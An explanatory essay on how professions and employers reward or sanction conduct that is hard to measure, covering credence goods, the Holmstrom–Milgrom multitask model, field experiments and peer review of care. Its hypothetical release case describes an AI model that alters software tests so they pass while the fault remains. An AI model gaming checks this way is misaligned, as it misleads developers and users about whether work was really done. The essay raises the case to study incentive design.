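# Tying professional rewards and sanctions to conduct that is hard to measure

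## How professions control the conduct of their members

A profession is an occupation whose members do expert work for other people, enter it through long training, follow a shared code of conduct, and answer to their peers when they break it. Medicine, law, accounting and engineering are the usual examples. The definition in the Australian Council of Professions' *What is a Profession?* also requires members to be ready to use their knowledge in the interest of others, and to follow a code that demands more than private morality would. In the sociologist Paul Starr's definition, which appears in *The Medical Professionalism of Korean Physicians*, a profession first of all regulates itself, through required training and discipline by colleagues, and is oriented toward service rather than profit.

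Few occupations police their own members as professions do. Customers often cannot judge a professional's work, even after paying for it. By contrast, nobody asks bakers to judge one another's bread, because anyone who eats it can do so.

### Work the client cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose qualities everyone knows. Clothes are a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine is an experience good, which the buyer can judge only after drinking it. With a credence good, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, so even afterwards the buyer often cannot tell whether the seller supplied the right thing.

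Car repair is the stock example of conduct that is hard to measure, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) works through it. When the owner collects the car and the engine runs, the mechanic may have replaced a part when a small adjustment would have been enough (overtreatment), or made the adjustment and billed for the part (overcharging). The mechanic may also have made a cheap fix when the car needed an expensive one (undertreatment). The owner may discover undertreatment when the car breaks down again, but a running engine looks the same after an honest repair as after an unnecessary or overbilled one.

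In an experiment described in *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended some. The study counts every such recommendation as fraud, which is probably too harsh, since a dentist can also be overcautious or wrong, and the patient cannot tell which. But the rate was significantly higher for patients of low socio-economic status than for those of high status, and honest error does not easily explain that difference.

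Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) is a classic account of medicine built on the patient's inability to judge the care being bought. Arrow pointed out that buyers of most goods learn from repeated purchases, their own or other people's, while a severe illness gives too few trials to learn from. Patients could pay doctors by results, paying less if they did not recover. But doctors would then bear the risk of bad luck and might well refuse it unless insurers took it over, and such insurance was not available. The patient therefore relies on trust. The doctor owes the patient best practice as part of the purchase, but the patient cannot check that it was provided.

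Strict entry requirements provide limited support for this trust. Arrow credits fellow economist Reuben Kessel with observing that they guarantee training but not continued good performance. Professions control their members' conduct after they qualify largely to try to maintain that performance.

### Principals, agents and three instruments

The problem also arises outside medicine, and economists have general terms for it. A principal wants something done, and an agent does it on the principal's behalf. The agent usually knows more about the work, including how much care went into it. A patient is a principal, and the doctor is the agent. In the Nobel Prize (2016) summary of that year's economics award, the principal is an employer and the agent is an employee whose actions the employer cannot directly observe.

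Professionals tend to have several principals who want different things. The company whose books an auditor checks also pays the auditor's fee, while the investors who rely on the audit may never meet the auditor. In an example from *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), a city commissions a bridge, but its citizens suffer if the bridge collapses. *What is a Profession?* (Kingsford Smith and Rogers) adds that many professionals now work as employees of large firms and have to satisfy both their profession's standards and powerful clients' demands.

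There are broadly three ways to influence an agent whom one cannot watch.

- **Sanctions** are penalties for bad conduct. A city withdraws the permit of a taxi driver who cheats passengers.
- **Pay** can make good conduct worth the agent's while. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example is again the taxi: because every fare includes a fixed charge, a driver gains by serving many passengers and has less reason to take one of them the long way round.
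- **Reputation** works through what other people hear. A garage that overcharges one customer loses the neighbours' business too, provided that somebody finds out.

That proviso matters a good deal for credence goods, since the customer who drove away happy will recommend the garage.

### Who can impose what

Licensing authorities, certifying bodies and professional associations can all reward or sanction practitioners, and people often confuse the credentials they grant. A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do the work, and the authority that grants it can revoke it. A certification is a voluntary mark of competence or conduct, and people may do the work without it. An association sets a code for its members and can discipline them, but membership does not in itself give permission to practise. In the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation*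 (2022), both a licence and a certification restrict who may use a title, but only a licence also restricts who may do the work.

A credential's name does not reliably show whether it is a licence or a certification. American states may call a schoolteacher's credential a certification, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016) treats it as a licence, because a state government issues it and the law requires it for many teaching jobs. A programmer's certificate in a particular programming language, by contrast, is a certification.

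The share of workers who hold a licence varies widely by occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 71.3% of American healthcare practitioners and technical workers held a licence, as did 59.8% of people in legal occupations. The share was 19.1% in architecture and engineering and 6.4% in computer and mathematical occupations. Most people who do engineering work in the United States, and nearly everyone who writes software, therefore have no licence that could be taken away for misconduct.

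Licensed professionals face the heaviest sanction, which is losing the right to practise. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline*, an American state board can reprimand a doctor, levy a fine, order further training, impose probation, restrict the licence (by removing the right to prescribe, for example), suspend it, or revoke it, which ends the doctor's right to practise in that state. The grounds typically include fraud, neglect of a patient and failure to meet the standard of care, which is the care a competent doctor would have given in the same situation. When one board disciplines a doctor who also holds a licence in another state, the Federation alerts that state's board within 24 hours, and that board can then open its own case.

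A professional association can take less from a member than a licensing board can. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) can expel a member or suspend one for up to two years, and under its *Explanations Of Sanctions* (2023) it must publish either decision. An accountant who loses membership but keeps a state licence can still practise. If a state revokes the licence, however, the association can expel the member without a hearing. Expulsion does damage a member's reputation, and the damage can last because the AICPA generally leaves notices of termination on its website for up to seven years (AICPA, 2025).

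Computing also has such an association, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Its procedures in 2022 let it admonish members, bar them from its conferences or publications, or expel them. A publication ban would hurt a researcher whose career depends on publishing, but a programmer at a company could be sanctioned and keep the same job.

The employer can dismiss someone, refuse a promotion or withhold a bonus, usually faster than any board can act, but it cannot stop the person from working for someone else. Of the three bodies, only the employer sees the work day by day, but it is also very often the one that gains most from having the work done quickly. Courts provide a further check. The law article *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* describes the duties of loyalty and care that professionals owe their clients, and liability for malpractice when bad advice falls below the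 profession's standard.

### Why some conduct leaves no number

Whoever rewards or sanctions professionals has to know what they did. According to the Nobel Prize summary, Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed separately in 1979 that an ideal contract ties an agent's pay to every outcome that might carry information about the agent's actions. Much professional conduct produces hardly any outcomes that carry such information.

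Results are a poor guide to a professional's conduct partly because harm can be rare or delayed. If an operation goes badly wrong for one patient in 1,000 under a careful surgeon and two in 1,000 under a careless one, carelessness doubles the risk, which any patient would want to know. Yet after 1,000 operations each, the careful surgeon has about one chance in four of having had two or more such failures, and the careless surgeon has about two chances in five of having had one or none. Even years of records would not reliably show which surgeon was careless. In auditing, the difficulty is delay. A weak audit can look exactly like a good one until a recession exposes problems in the accounts, and by then the auditor may have moved to another firm.

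Malpractice claim counts are not a reliable measure of a doctor's conduct. The Federation of State Medical Boards warns that the numbers depend on a doctor's specialty, patients, location and years in practice, and that insurers sometimes settle without consulting the doctor or establishing fault. Boards use the counts only as a reason to look into a doctor's conduct.

It is also hard to tell who deserves reward or sanction when several people contribute to the same work. Suppose one engineer designs a footbridge, a colleague checks the calculations, a contractor swaps one type of bolt for another, and an inspector signs the form. Each of them can blame the other three if the bridge cracks, and nobody can say whose care kept it up if it stands for eighty years.

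Avoided disasters also can't be seen or counted. An auditor who talks a client out of booking a doubtful sale in December may have prevented a scandal, but the auditor's firm can see only an annoyed client and a late report.

Finally, people can game the measure. A hospital that ranks its surgeons by their patients' death rate gives each of them a reason to turn away the sickest patients, so the rate falls even though no surgeon has operated any better. More years of data help when harm is rare, and better records help when many people contribute to an outcome, but the temptation to game a measure grows with the reward attached to it.

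### Ten working days before a release

All of this applies to a small case from AI development. A team has ten working days before its company releases a new model. The figures the company will publish include the model's score on a coding benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. In a typical task, the model has to repair a fault in a piece of software, and automatic tests then check the repair. The team has noticed that the model sometimes alters the tests so that they pass even though the fault is still there.

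In the ten days, the team has time either to raise the score or to find out why the model alters the tests, but not both. Raising the score is a measured task, because its result is a number that others can check. The investigation is an unmeasured task, meaning work that matters but produces no reliable number. It is also safety work, which is effort to find, report or reduce a system's risks, including advice to delay its release.

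The managers will see the score. If the team gains two points, the gain appears on a chart next to the competitors' results, where everyone in the company can read it. The investigation might find a cause and a fix, but it might equally end with notes saying the cause is still unclear, or with a recommendation to postpone, which a manager would be especially unhappy to read on day nine. It could even lower the score, if some of the passes turn out to have come from altered tests.

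This case has every difficulty found in the older professions. Any harm may reach a customer months later, when software that passed its tests fails in use. By then dozens of people will have worked on the model. If the team finds the cause and removes it, the harm never occurs, and it is hard to get promoted for preventing it. The score can also be gamed, in this case by the same behaviour the team would be investigating.

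Sharma wrote in 2023 that engineers are rewarded for building new things fast, and that safety considerations at best cause delay. Engineers therefore shift their effort towards what is measured, which economists call the multitask problem. A doctor under similar pressure could at least point to a licensing board, but the AI team ordinarily has none, although Sharma and others have proposed licences for AI engineers. A computing association can expel its members but does not set their pay. During these ten days, the employer's managers, who are looking at the chart, therefore control nearly all the team's rewards and sanctions.

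## Why paying for what is measured draws effort from what is not

The managers in the ten-day case hope for a safe release but reward a higher score. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes this kind of mismatch. It starts from the observation that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. In one of Kerr's examples, society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research.

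In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. A university, for example, needs research and may reasonably expect most professors to teach decently without a bonus. How reliable that expectation is depends on how much the professors care about teaching and how much research cuts into the time for it. A 1991 economic model includes both factors.

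### A model with two kinds of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the multitask problem its standard form. It began with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the narrow skills on the test. Earlier models of incentive pay could not represent the opponents' worry, because the agent in them had a single task and could only choose how hard to work at it.

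A small version of the model is enough to show the mechanism. An agent puts effort t₁ into a measured task and effort t₂ into an unmeasured one, and picks the pair that makes this sum as large as possible:

βt₁ + mt₂ − ½(t₁² + t₂²) − γt₁t₂

The first two terms are the agent's benefits from working. β is the reward for each unit of measured effort, and m is the agent's own motive for the unmeasured task, such as conscience or curiosity. The other terms represent how tiring the effort is. Because of the squares, each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the hour before. γ, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. When it is above zero, effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, as when both must fit into the same ten days.

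The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. For the measured task that point comes where β = t₁ + γt₂, and for the unmeasured task where m = t₂ + γt₁. Solving the two equations together gives:

t₁ = (β − γm)/(1 − γ²)

t₂ = (m − γβ)/(1 − γ²)

In the second formula, β has a minus sign, so whenever γ is above zero, a higher reward for measured work lowers effort on unmeasured work, even though the unmeasured task itself has not changed.

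Suppose γ = 0.5 and m = 1, and a unit of unmeasured work is worth three times as much to the employer as a unit of measured work. In the table, r is an additional reward for unmeasured work.

| | β | r | t₁ | t₂ | Total value (t₁ + 3t₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward for measured work | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| High reward for measured work | 1.6 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.27 | 2.27 |
| High reward for measured work, plus a reward for unmeasured work | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 4.93 |

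When the employer doubles β from 0.8 to 1.6, measured effort rises from 0.40 to 1.47, which will please a manager who sees only that figure. But unmeasured effort falls by two thirds, from 0.80 to 0.27, and the total value of the work drops from 2.80 to 2.27, even though the agent puts in more effort overall. At β = 2, the agent would stop doing the unmeasured work altogether.

Each extra unit of measured effort displaces γ units of unmeasured effort, so the employer loses from a raise only if γ times the value of unmeasured work relative to measured work is more than 1. Here the product is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, so the employer loses. If unmeasured work were worth only one and a half times as much as measured work, the product would be 0.75 and the raise would increase total value.

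In the last row the employer keeps the high β and adds r = 0.8, so m + r replaces m in the formulas. Unmeasured effort rises to 1.33 and total value to 4.93. Sanctions, pay and reputation are three ways to supply r. An engineer may investigate a strange test result for fear of losing a licence, for a bonus that depends on a panel's opinion, or to earn the respect of colleagues. If r is money, both rewards together cost the employer 2.56, against 2.35 for the high β alone. The extra 0.21 looks like excellent value, but supplying r requires someone to find out first roughly how much unmeasured work the agent did.

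Sanctions, pay and reputation can all draw effort toward what is measured. In 2002 the American agency that runs Medicare began to publish some of the quality measures its inspectors collected in nursing homes. According to IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a review of the evidence by the economist Ann Bartel, one study found that the homes improved on the published measures and got significantly worse on the unpublished ones. The shift required no bonus, because publicity alone made some kinds of quality count for more than others. The data did not show whether residents were worse off overall.

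### When the effect disappears or reverses

The result depends on γ being above zero. When γ is below zero, the tasks help each other, and a reward for one also increases effort on the other. With γ = −0.5, the same doubling of β raises unmeasured effort from 1.87 to 2.40. For example, a teacher may find it easier to lead a good discussion about a book once the class reads fluently, in which case test-based pay looks a good deal better. This requires that doing one task makes the other easier to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that there is no similar effect when the two results are merely worth more together. Customers may well prefer a model that is both capable and safe, but their preference doesn't give the team extra days to work on both.

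The result also depends on m being above zero. An agent with no motive of their own does no unmeasured work at any β, so raising β cannot reduce that work, and doubling β doubles the measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking unpaid. The multitask problem therefore arises with people who would have done some of the unmeasured work anyway. The small model keeps m fixed. If the bonus weakens the agent's own motives, which psychologists and economists call crowding out, the loss is larger than the table shows.

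The problem is worse when the second activity raises the measure but is worthless or harmful to the employer. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, gives Volkswagen as an example. In 2008 its leaders planned a drastic increase in American sales and promised executives and engineers large rewards for reaching the targets. Employees could have reached them by building better cars, but cheating turned out to be easier, and they disguised the emissions of the company's diesel engines.

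At the American bank Wells Fargo, branch managers had strong incentives to sell existing customers more products, and some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture (Holmström, 2016), puts the bank's profit from these empty accounts at $2.6 million and its penalties at $185 million. Thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned. The AI team would only have to leave the altered tests alone, which is less blatant than opening accounts without customers' knowledge.

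### Noise and risk

So far the measure has depended on effort alone. Most real measures also depend on luck, and most people dislike pay that goes up and down for reasons outside their control. An employer who ties pay to a noisy measure has to pay more on average to keep the same person. For an agent with a single task, the formula in Holmström's lecture for the best reward rate is, in slightly different letters:

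β = 1/(1 + ρσ²c″)

Here ρ is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the measure, and c″ is how fast extra effort becomes more tiring. With an exact measure, σ² is zero and β is 1, so the agent receives the full value of each extra unit of output. If c″ is 1, the best rate is a half when ρσ² is 1 and a fifth when ρσ² is 4.

Applying this formula to each task separately would mean paying a salesperson a high rate for the quantity sold, which is easy to count, and a low rate for the firm's reputation, which shows up only in patchy and biased customer feedback. Holmström explains why this is a mistake when the tasks compete for the salesperson's time. A small cut from the full rate on quantity loses the firm almost nothing, because the last bit of selling effort was barely worthwhile. After the cut, the salesperson gives up less pay by spending time on reputation, so the firm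 gains from the extra attention to it.

An agent who can shift attention freely between the two tasks will do both only when they pay the same rate. The firm then has to lower the rate for quantity to whatever it can sensibly pay on the noisy measure of reputation. If the firm has no measure of reputation at all, the best rate for both is zero, provided the agent will do some work without an incentive.

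An employer should therefore not pay for a result merely because it can measure that result well. A benchmark score is far more precise than anyone's opinion of an investigation, but when raising the score and doing the investigation compete for the same ten days, a bonus for the score still draws time away from the investigation.

β is a constant rate, so a sale earns the same whenever it happens. Many real bonuses instead start at a target or become more generous as sales add up, which gives people a reason to change when they close deals. At a large software vendor described by IZA World of Labor, commissions grew with the value of the deals already closed in the quarter. Salespeople bunched their deals on the last day of the quarter and offered bigger discounts to do so, which cost the company 6–8% of its revenue.

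### Weaker rewards, separate jobs and fewer distractions

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for everything that competes with it for the agent's effort. If nobody can measure the task at all, only the second method is left.

The simplest application is a low-powered incentive, meaning pay that varies little or not at all with measured results. In the numerical example, a fixed salary does better than either of the first two rows. With β at zero, the agent does only unmeasured work, t₂ is 1.00, and the total value is 3.00. No employer could accept an agent who never does the measured task. The example is extreme because it gives the agent no motive of their own to do that task, whereas most programmers who work on a benchmark want it to go well.

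Holmstrom and Milgrom used the argument to explain why home renovation contracts seldom penalise builders for delays, which can be miserable for the owner, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that a homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, and that a builder racing a deadline will skimp on these. Commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality and can safely pay for speed as well. The argument applies even to a builder who is indifferent to risk. They also mention a more mundane explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would make a deadline clause unworkable.

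Fast-food chains show the same pattern. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Franchisees own the future value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it even when they have a strong incentive to increase sales. A hired manager with the same sales incentive could sacrifice the restaurant's future value to raise current sales, then leave.

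An employer may find it hard to weaken incentives if its rivals do not. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole model firms that compete for talented staff. A high bonus rate is worth most to the most productive workers, so firms bid the rate up to attract them, and effort moves away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. A firm that went back to fixed salaries would risk losing its best people to a rival. This competition can reduce efficiency more than a single dominant employer would by setting incentives too weak.

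Another remedy is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two identical workers, the best arrangement gives one worker all the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other all the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak incentives and a lighter workload. The workers share no tasks, because two people responsible for the same noisy result would both bear the risk. An AI company could likewise make one team responsible for the score and another for the altered tests.

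Tasks cannot always be divided between workers this way. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care, and an employer cannot assign speed to one person and care to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can group tasks. The model also leaves out the effect that one team's work can have on another team's score. This matters in the ten-day case, where the investigators' findings might lower the score of the team with the bonus, giving that team a reason to keep them away from its work.

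Finally, an employer can forbid the competing activity. Many offices used to ban personal telephone calls, because a ban is much easier to enforce than a limit of, say, 2% of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such bans make most sense where the employer cannot measure and reward the main job well. A salesperson on commission can be left to make private calls, since every call costs the salesperson money, but an official on a fixed salary loses no pay by chatting, so the office needs rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigidity of bureaucracies partly as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. By the same logic, the AI company's managers could ban all work on the score until the investigation is finished.

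Firms also try to measure more of the job, as Britain did when it paid family doctors for quality. Bartel's review describes a distributor of heating and plumbing products that replaced a bonus based on branch profits with one based on 16 equally weighted measures, including customer and employee satisfaction. Sales rose relative to a similar division that kept the old bonus, but so did costs, and profits did not improve. Profits did rise in branches with experienced managers, who apparently understood how to manage 16 targets. The large number of measures was a sign that the committee designing the scheme could not agree on a shorter list.

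### What happened in the Chinese factories

To test the theory properly, researchers have to observe work that the employer does not. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this in five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian. The 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Their employers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of it for quality, and did not record who had made which item. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and noted who had made it.

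After a baseline period, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit they produced above an hourly target. The target averaged 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter encouraging them to work hard. The groups then swapped conditions. The bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay.

With the bonus, output was 16.2% higher than with the encouraging letter alone, and the estimated defect rate was 72.4% higher. The defect estimate needs some care because about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny constant to compare the rates in percentage terms. They report that the size of the constant did not affect the results. The raw average defect rate rose by about a third, from 1.2% to 1.6%, so both measures moved in the direction the theory predicts.

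The factories may still have come out ahead, since the rise in output outweighed the rise in defects. This fits the model, in which a raise does harm only if the neglected work is valuable enough. A badly packed clock is a small loss, but missing a fault in a bridge or an audit can do far more harm than the time saved was worth.

Nearly all of the effect came from workers whose normal pay was a fixed hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers who already earned a piece rate (a payment for each item), output rose by only 3.7% and the defect rate did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that these workers were already producing about as fast as they could. The contrast also appears in the published version of the study (Hong and colleagues, 2018). This contrast is somewhat weaker evidence than the effect of the bonus itself, because the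 researchers randomly assigned the bonus but not each factory's ordinary pay system.

The encouraging letter cost almost nothing and raised output by about 9% over the baseline. It had no significant effect on defects once the researchers allowed for differences between workers.

### Why other experiments found less

Many other studies have found little or no loss of quality. *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) compared workers on a piece rate with workers on a fixed wage and found that, contrary to the standard model's prediction, the piece-rate workers did better work. The researchers' explanation is that workers do not know how closely the employer can check on them. They take an offer to pay by the piece as a sign that the employer is good at checking, so they take more care over quality as well. In the small model, the offer raises β and unintentionally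 supplies some r.

This shows where the Chinese result applies rather than contradicting it. The factory workers knew how their employers inspected items and that nobody could trace a bad one back to them. A bonus for speed gave them no reason to think either had changed. In an earlier experiment by Hossain and List at one of the same factories, managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it.

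Hong and colleagues also describe what happened when the *Journal of Public Economics* paid its referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who did not know them, became slightly shorter.

A penalty for bad work can have the same effect as being watched. In the 1990s the American company Safelite began paying its installers for each car windshield they fitted, and productivity rose by over 40% within a year. Quality fell at first, according to IZA World of Labor. Safelite then required installers to repair their faulty work before taking new jobs, so a careless installation took up time they could have spent earning. This works for windshields because faults are discovered and the company knows who fitted the glass.

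The evidence on teachers, whose pay was the original example, is mixed. In experiments in Kenya and India, performance pay improved the results it rewarded without harming those it did not reward. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. The Atlanta case shows that people can inflate a measure under pressure, but unlike the experiments it has no comparison group, and it doesn't show how much teaching suffered.

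### Lawyers and doctors

There is less evidence about professionals. An international law firm in Bartel's review had paid its partners solely by the hours they billed to clients, which gave them no reason to train junior lawyers or pass them work. The firm reduced the rate for billed hours and added a bonus that depended partly on judgements of other contributions. Partners then billed fewer hours and spent significantly more time on unbilled work, and their teams' profits rose in the short term. The researchers could not estimate the long-term effect. Fewer than 10% of law firms now pay partners by a formula based on billed hours.

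Doctors in Quebec responded similarly when the province moved them from a fee for each service to a fixed daily payment plus smaller fees. They provided fewer services and spent more time on each one. We would expect both changes from a lower β under Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument. Bartel counts the longer time as better care, and it may well have been, but minutes are also just easy to measure.

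## How peers judge conduct that has no measure

The Quebec doctors' minutes were easy to count, but only someone who knows medicine can tell whether a doctor used them well. Where no measure exists, professions rely on such people to compare what a practitioner did with the standard of care, which is the care expected of a competent colleague.

### Reasonable care and customary care

Most people owe each other only ordinary reasonable care. A driver has to drive as a sensible person would, and a jury can decide what is sensible without hearing from other drivers. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the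 court reasoned that a whole trade can lag behind in adopting new equipment.

Courts usually treat professionals differently from other defendants by letting the profession's own practice set the malpractice standard, as *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* describes. A surgeon who operates as competent surgeons do is therefore fairly safe from liability, even if a jury would have preferred something else. This makes sense when outsiders can't judge the work, but it also lets a profession protect its bad habits. A practitioner who departs from custom faces a greater risk of liability, even when the new method is better. Some legal scholars argue that this steers inventors toward small improvements on existing practice.

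Peers can also judge conduct by customary care only where a custom exists. The AI team that found its model altering tests could not point to a settled practice on how long to investigate before a release. A panel judging the team would have to rely on what seems reasonable, which is much harder to predict.

### Judging the decision or the result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, explain when a result is fair evidence about a decision. An evaluator often doesn't know everything the practitioner knew, and then a disaster makes it more likely that the practitioner ignored a warning. That is why it is reasonable to set up an inquiry after a space shuttle accident and not after a successful flight. But if the evaluator has all the information the practitioner had, the result adds nothing, and marking the decision down because it ended badly is outcome bias.

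Suppose two doctors recommend the same heart operation, which kills 8% of patients. The first studies the tests and explains the risk, but the patient dies. The second recommends surgery without opening the file, but the patient happens to be a good candidate and goes home well. A panel that judged results would punish the careful doctor. If it judged the process instead, it would clear the careful doctor and find against the careless one, but it would probably never hear about the careless one, because a healthy patient has no reason to complain. Somebody would have to inspect cases that ended well to find that doctor.

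Suppose two engineers each sign off on a balcony design. The first thinks the load figures look low, writes to the designer, receives a new calculation, and files both the letter and the calculation before signing. The second signs without looking at the drawings. If both balconies later crack, the first engineer's file contains a written doubt that a hostile lawyer could use, while the second engineer's file contains none. If panels treat written doubts as admissions of fault, engineers will learn not to write them down. A panel therefore has to ask which checks a competent engineer would have made, and count a missing record of a required check against the person who signed.

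Writing down a doubt is not a defence in itself. An engineer who notes that the loads look low, then signs off the same afternoon without asking anyone, has arguably behaved worse than one who never checked them.

### How a panel reaches a finding

A panel needs a norm that existed when the practitioner acted, such as a code, a clinical guideline or a technical standard. It also needs a record made at the time, because people who know how things turned out remember their own reasoning as better than it was. Experts then testify about what a competent colleague would have done. The accuser has the burden of proof and normally must show that the failing more likely than not occurred. Some American licensing boards apply a stricter test, "clear and convincing" evidence. The board decides separately what to do with the finding.

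Hospital reviews of deaths follow similar steps, and researchers have studied them closely. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), 67 experienced doctors read the records of 3,400 patients who had died in 34 English hospital trusts. For each patient, the reviewer decided whether a problem in care, including a failure to act, had contributed to the death. If so, the reviewer judged how likely it was that the death had been avoidable.

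The researchers counted a death as avoidable if the reviewer put the likelihood above 50%, the "more likely than not" test. By that test, 123 deaths (3.6%) were avoidable. Reviewers called 74 of them "probably" avoidable, saw strong evidence in 45, and were certain about only 4. A panel that required strong evidence would have made 49 findings instead of 123. An avoidable death does not necessarily involve misconduct, but the example shows how many findings can depend on the standard of proof alone.

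### Promises that no court can enforce

Employers use the same kind of judgement to set pay, and economists call it subjective evaluation. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, was famous for paying by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's opinion of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. The example comes from *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993), a working paper published as an article the following year.

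A court can check how many pieces a worker made, but not whether the worker was dependable. An employer can therefore promise a bonus for dependability, get the work, and then claim the worker wasn't dependable. Baker and colleagues ask when a worker should believe the promise.

In their model, a good result is worth 1 to the firm, and the worker chooses the probability a of producing one, at a personal cost of ca². The firm promises a bonus b for a good result. A worker who trusts the firm picks a = b/2c. The firm also pays a base salary just high enough to match w, the value of the worker's best alternative. Its expected profit per period is then:

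V(b) = b/2c − b²/4c − w

Now suppose the worker has produced a good result. The firm can save b by refusing to pay, but the worker will never trust it again, and the firm loses V(b) in every later period. At an interest rate of i, that stream of profit is worth V(b)/i today. The promise is credible only if:

V(b)/i ≥ b

Future dealings have to be worth at least as much as the firm would gain by breaking its word. With c = 3 and w = 0.02, a bonus of 1 produces the ideal level of effort and yields a profit of 0.063 per period. At an interest rate of 5%, future dealings are worth 1.27, more than the bonus, so the firm will pay. At 7% they are worth only 0.90, and the largest bonus the firm can credibly promise is about 0.89. At 10% it can't credibly promise any bonus.

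A chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the true rate is 5% and there is also a 5% chance in each period that the relationship ends, the firm behaves as if the rate were 10.5%, and its promise is no longer credible. Workers therefore have less reason to trust a promise about next year's bonus from a manager who expects to leave in the spring. However, the firm's promise can hold even if each worker stays for only one period, as long as every newcomer learns how the firm treated the earlier ones.

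More surprisingly, a better objective measure can make the promise of a subjective bonus less credible, or not credible at all. A firm with a good measure can cheat a worker and still be quite profitable by paying for the measured result alone, so it has less to lose. Baker and colleagues describe a measure's distortion by how much the effect of effort on the number varies compared with its effect on real value. Zero means the number tracks real value exactly. In the example above, at 5% interest, the full bonus is credible if distortion is at least 1.5. At a distortion of 1, the largest credible bonus is 0.8, and at a distortion below about 0.43, no subjective bonus is credible.

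If the measure is so distorted that the firm could not make a profit by relying on it alone, improving the measure helps. Failing to pay a promised bonus would still end the business, and the relationship is now worth more, so the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus.

The model also assumes that the manager and the worker see the same result. Real managers make mistakes, some of them systematic. The economist Canice Prendergast and others describe managers who give nearly everyone a good rating because bad ones are unpleasant to deliver (leniency), who give ratings so similar that they hardly distinguish anyone (compression), and who reward people they like (favouritism). Prendergast also argued in the 1990s that workers whose pay depends on a manager's opinion have a reason to tell the manager what the manager already believes, which is a serious flaw in a scheme meant to reward people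 for raising doubts.

According to IZA World of Labor, workers may spend time trying to win over their evaluators instead of doing their jobs, and the evaluations take up a lot of senior managers' time. Evaluations work better where employees already trust the managers.

Peers can be lenient too. In the English hospital reviews, the share of deaths that doctors judged avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13. Hogan and colleagues list a growing reluctance to criticise other clinicians as one possible reason, along with sicker patients, a reworded question and better care.

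### How often reviewers agree

If two competent reviewers disagree about the same file, the finding depends partly on who reviewed it. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The correction for chance matters when failings are rare. Two reviewers who each pick 50 of 1,000 deaths at random to call avoidable will still agree on about 905, nearly all of which both cleared.

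Hogan and colleagues had two doctors read each of 486 records and found only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (kappa 0.45). If two reviewers each judged 50 deaths avoidable, this level of agreement would mean that only about 24 deaths were on both lists.

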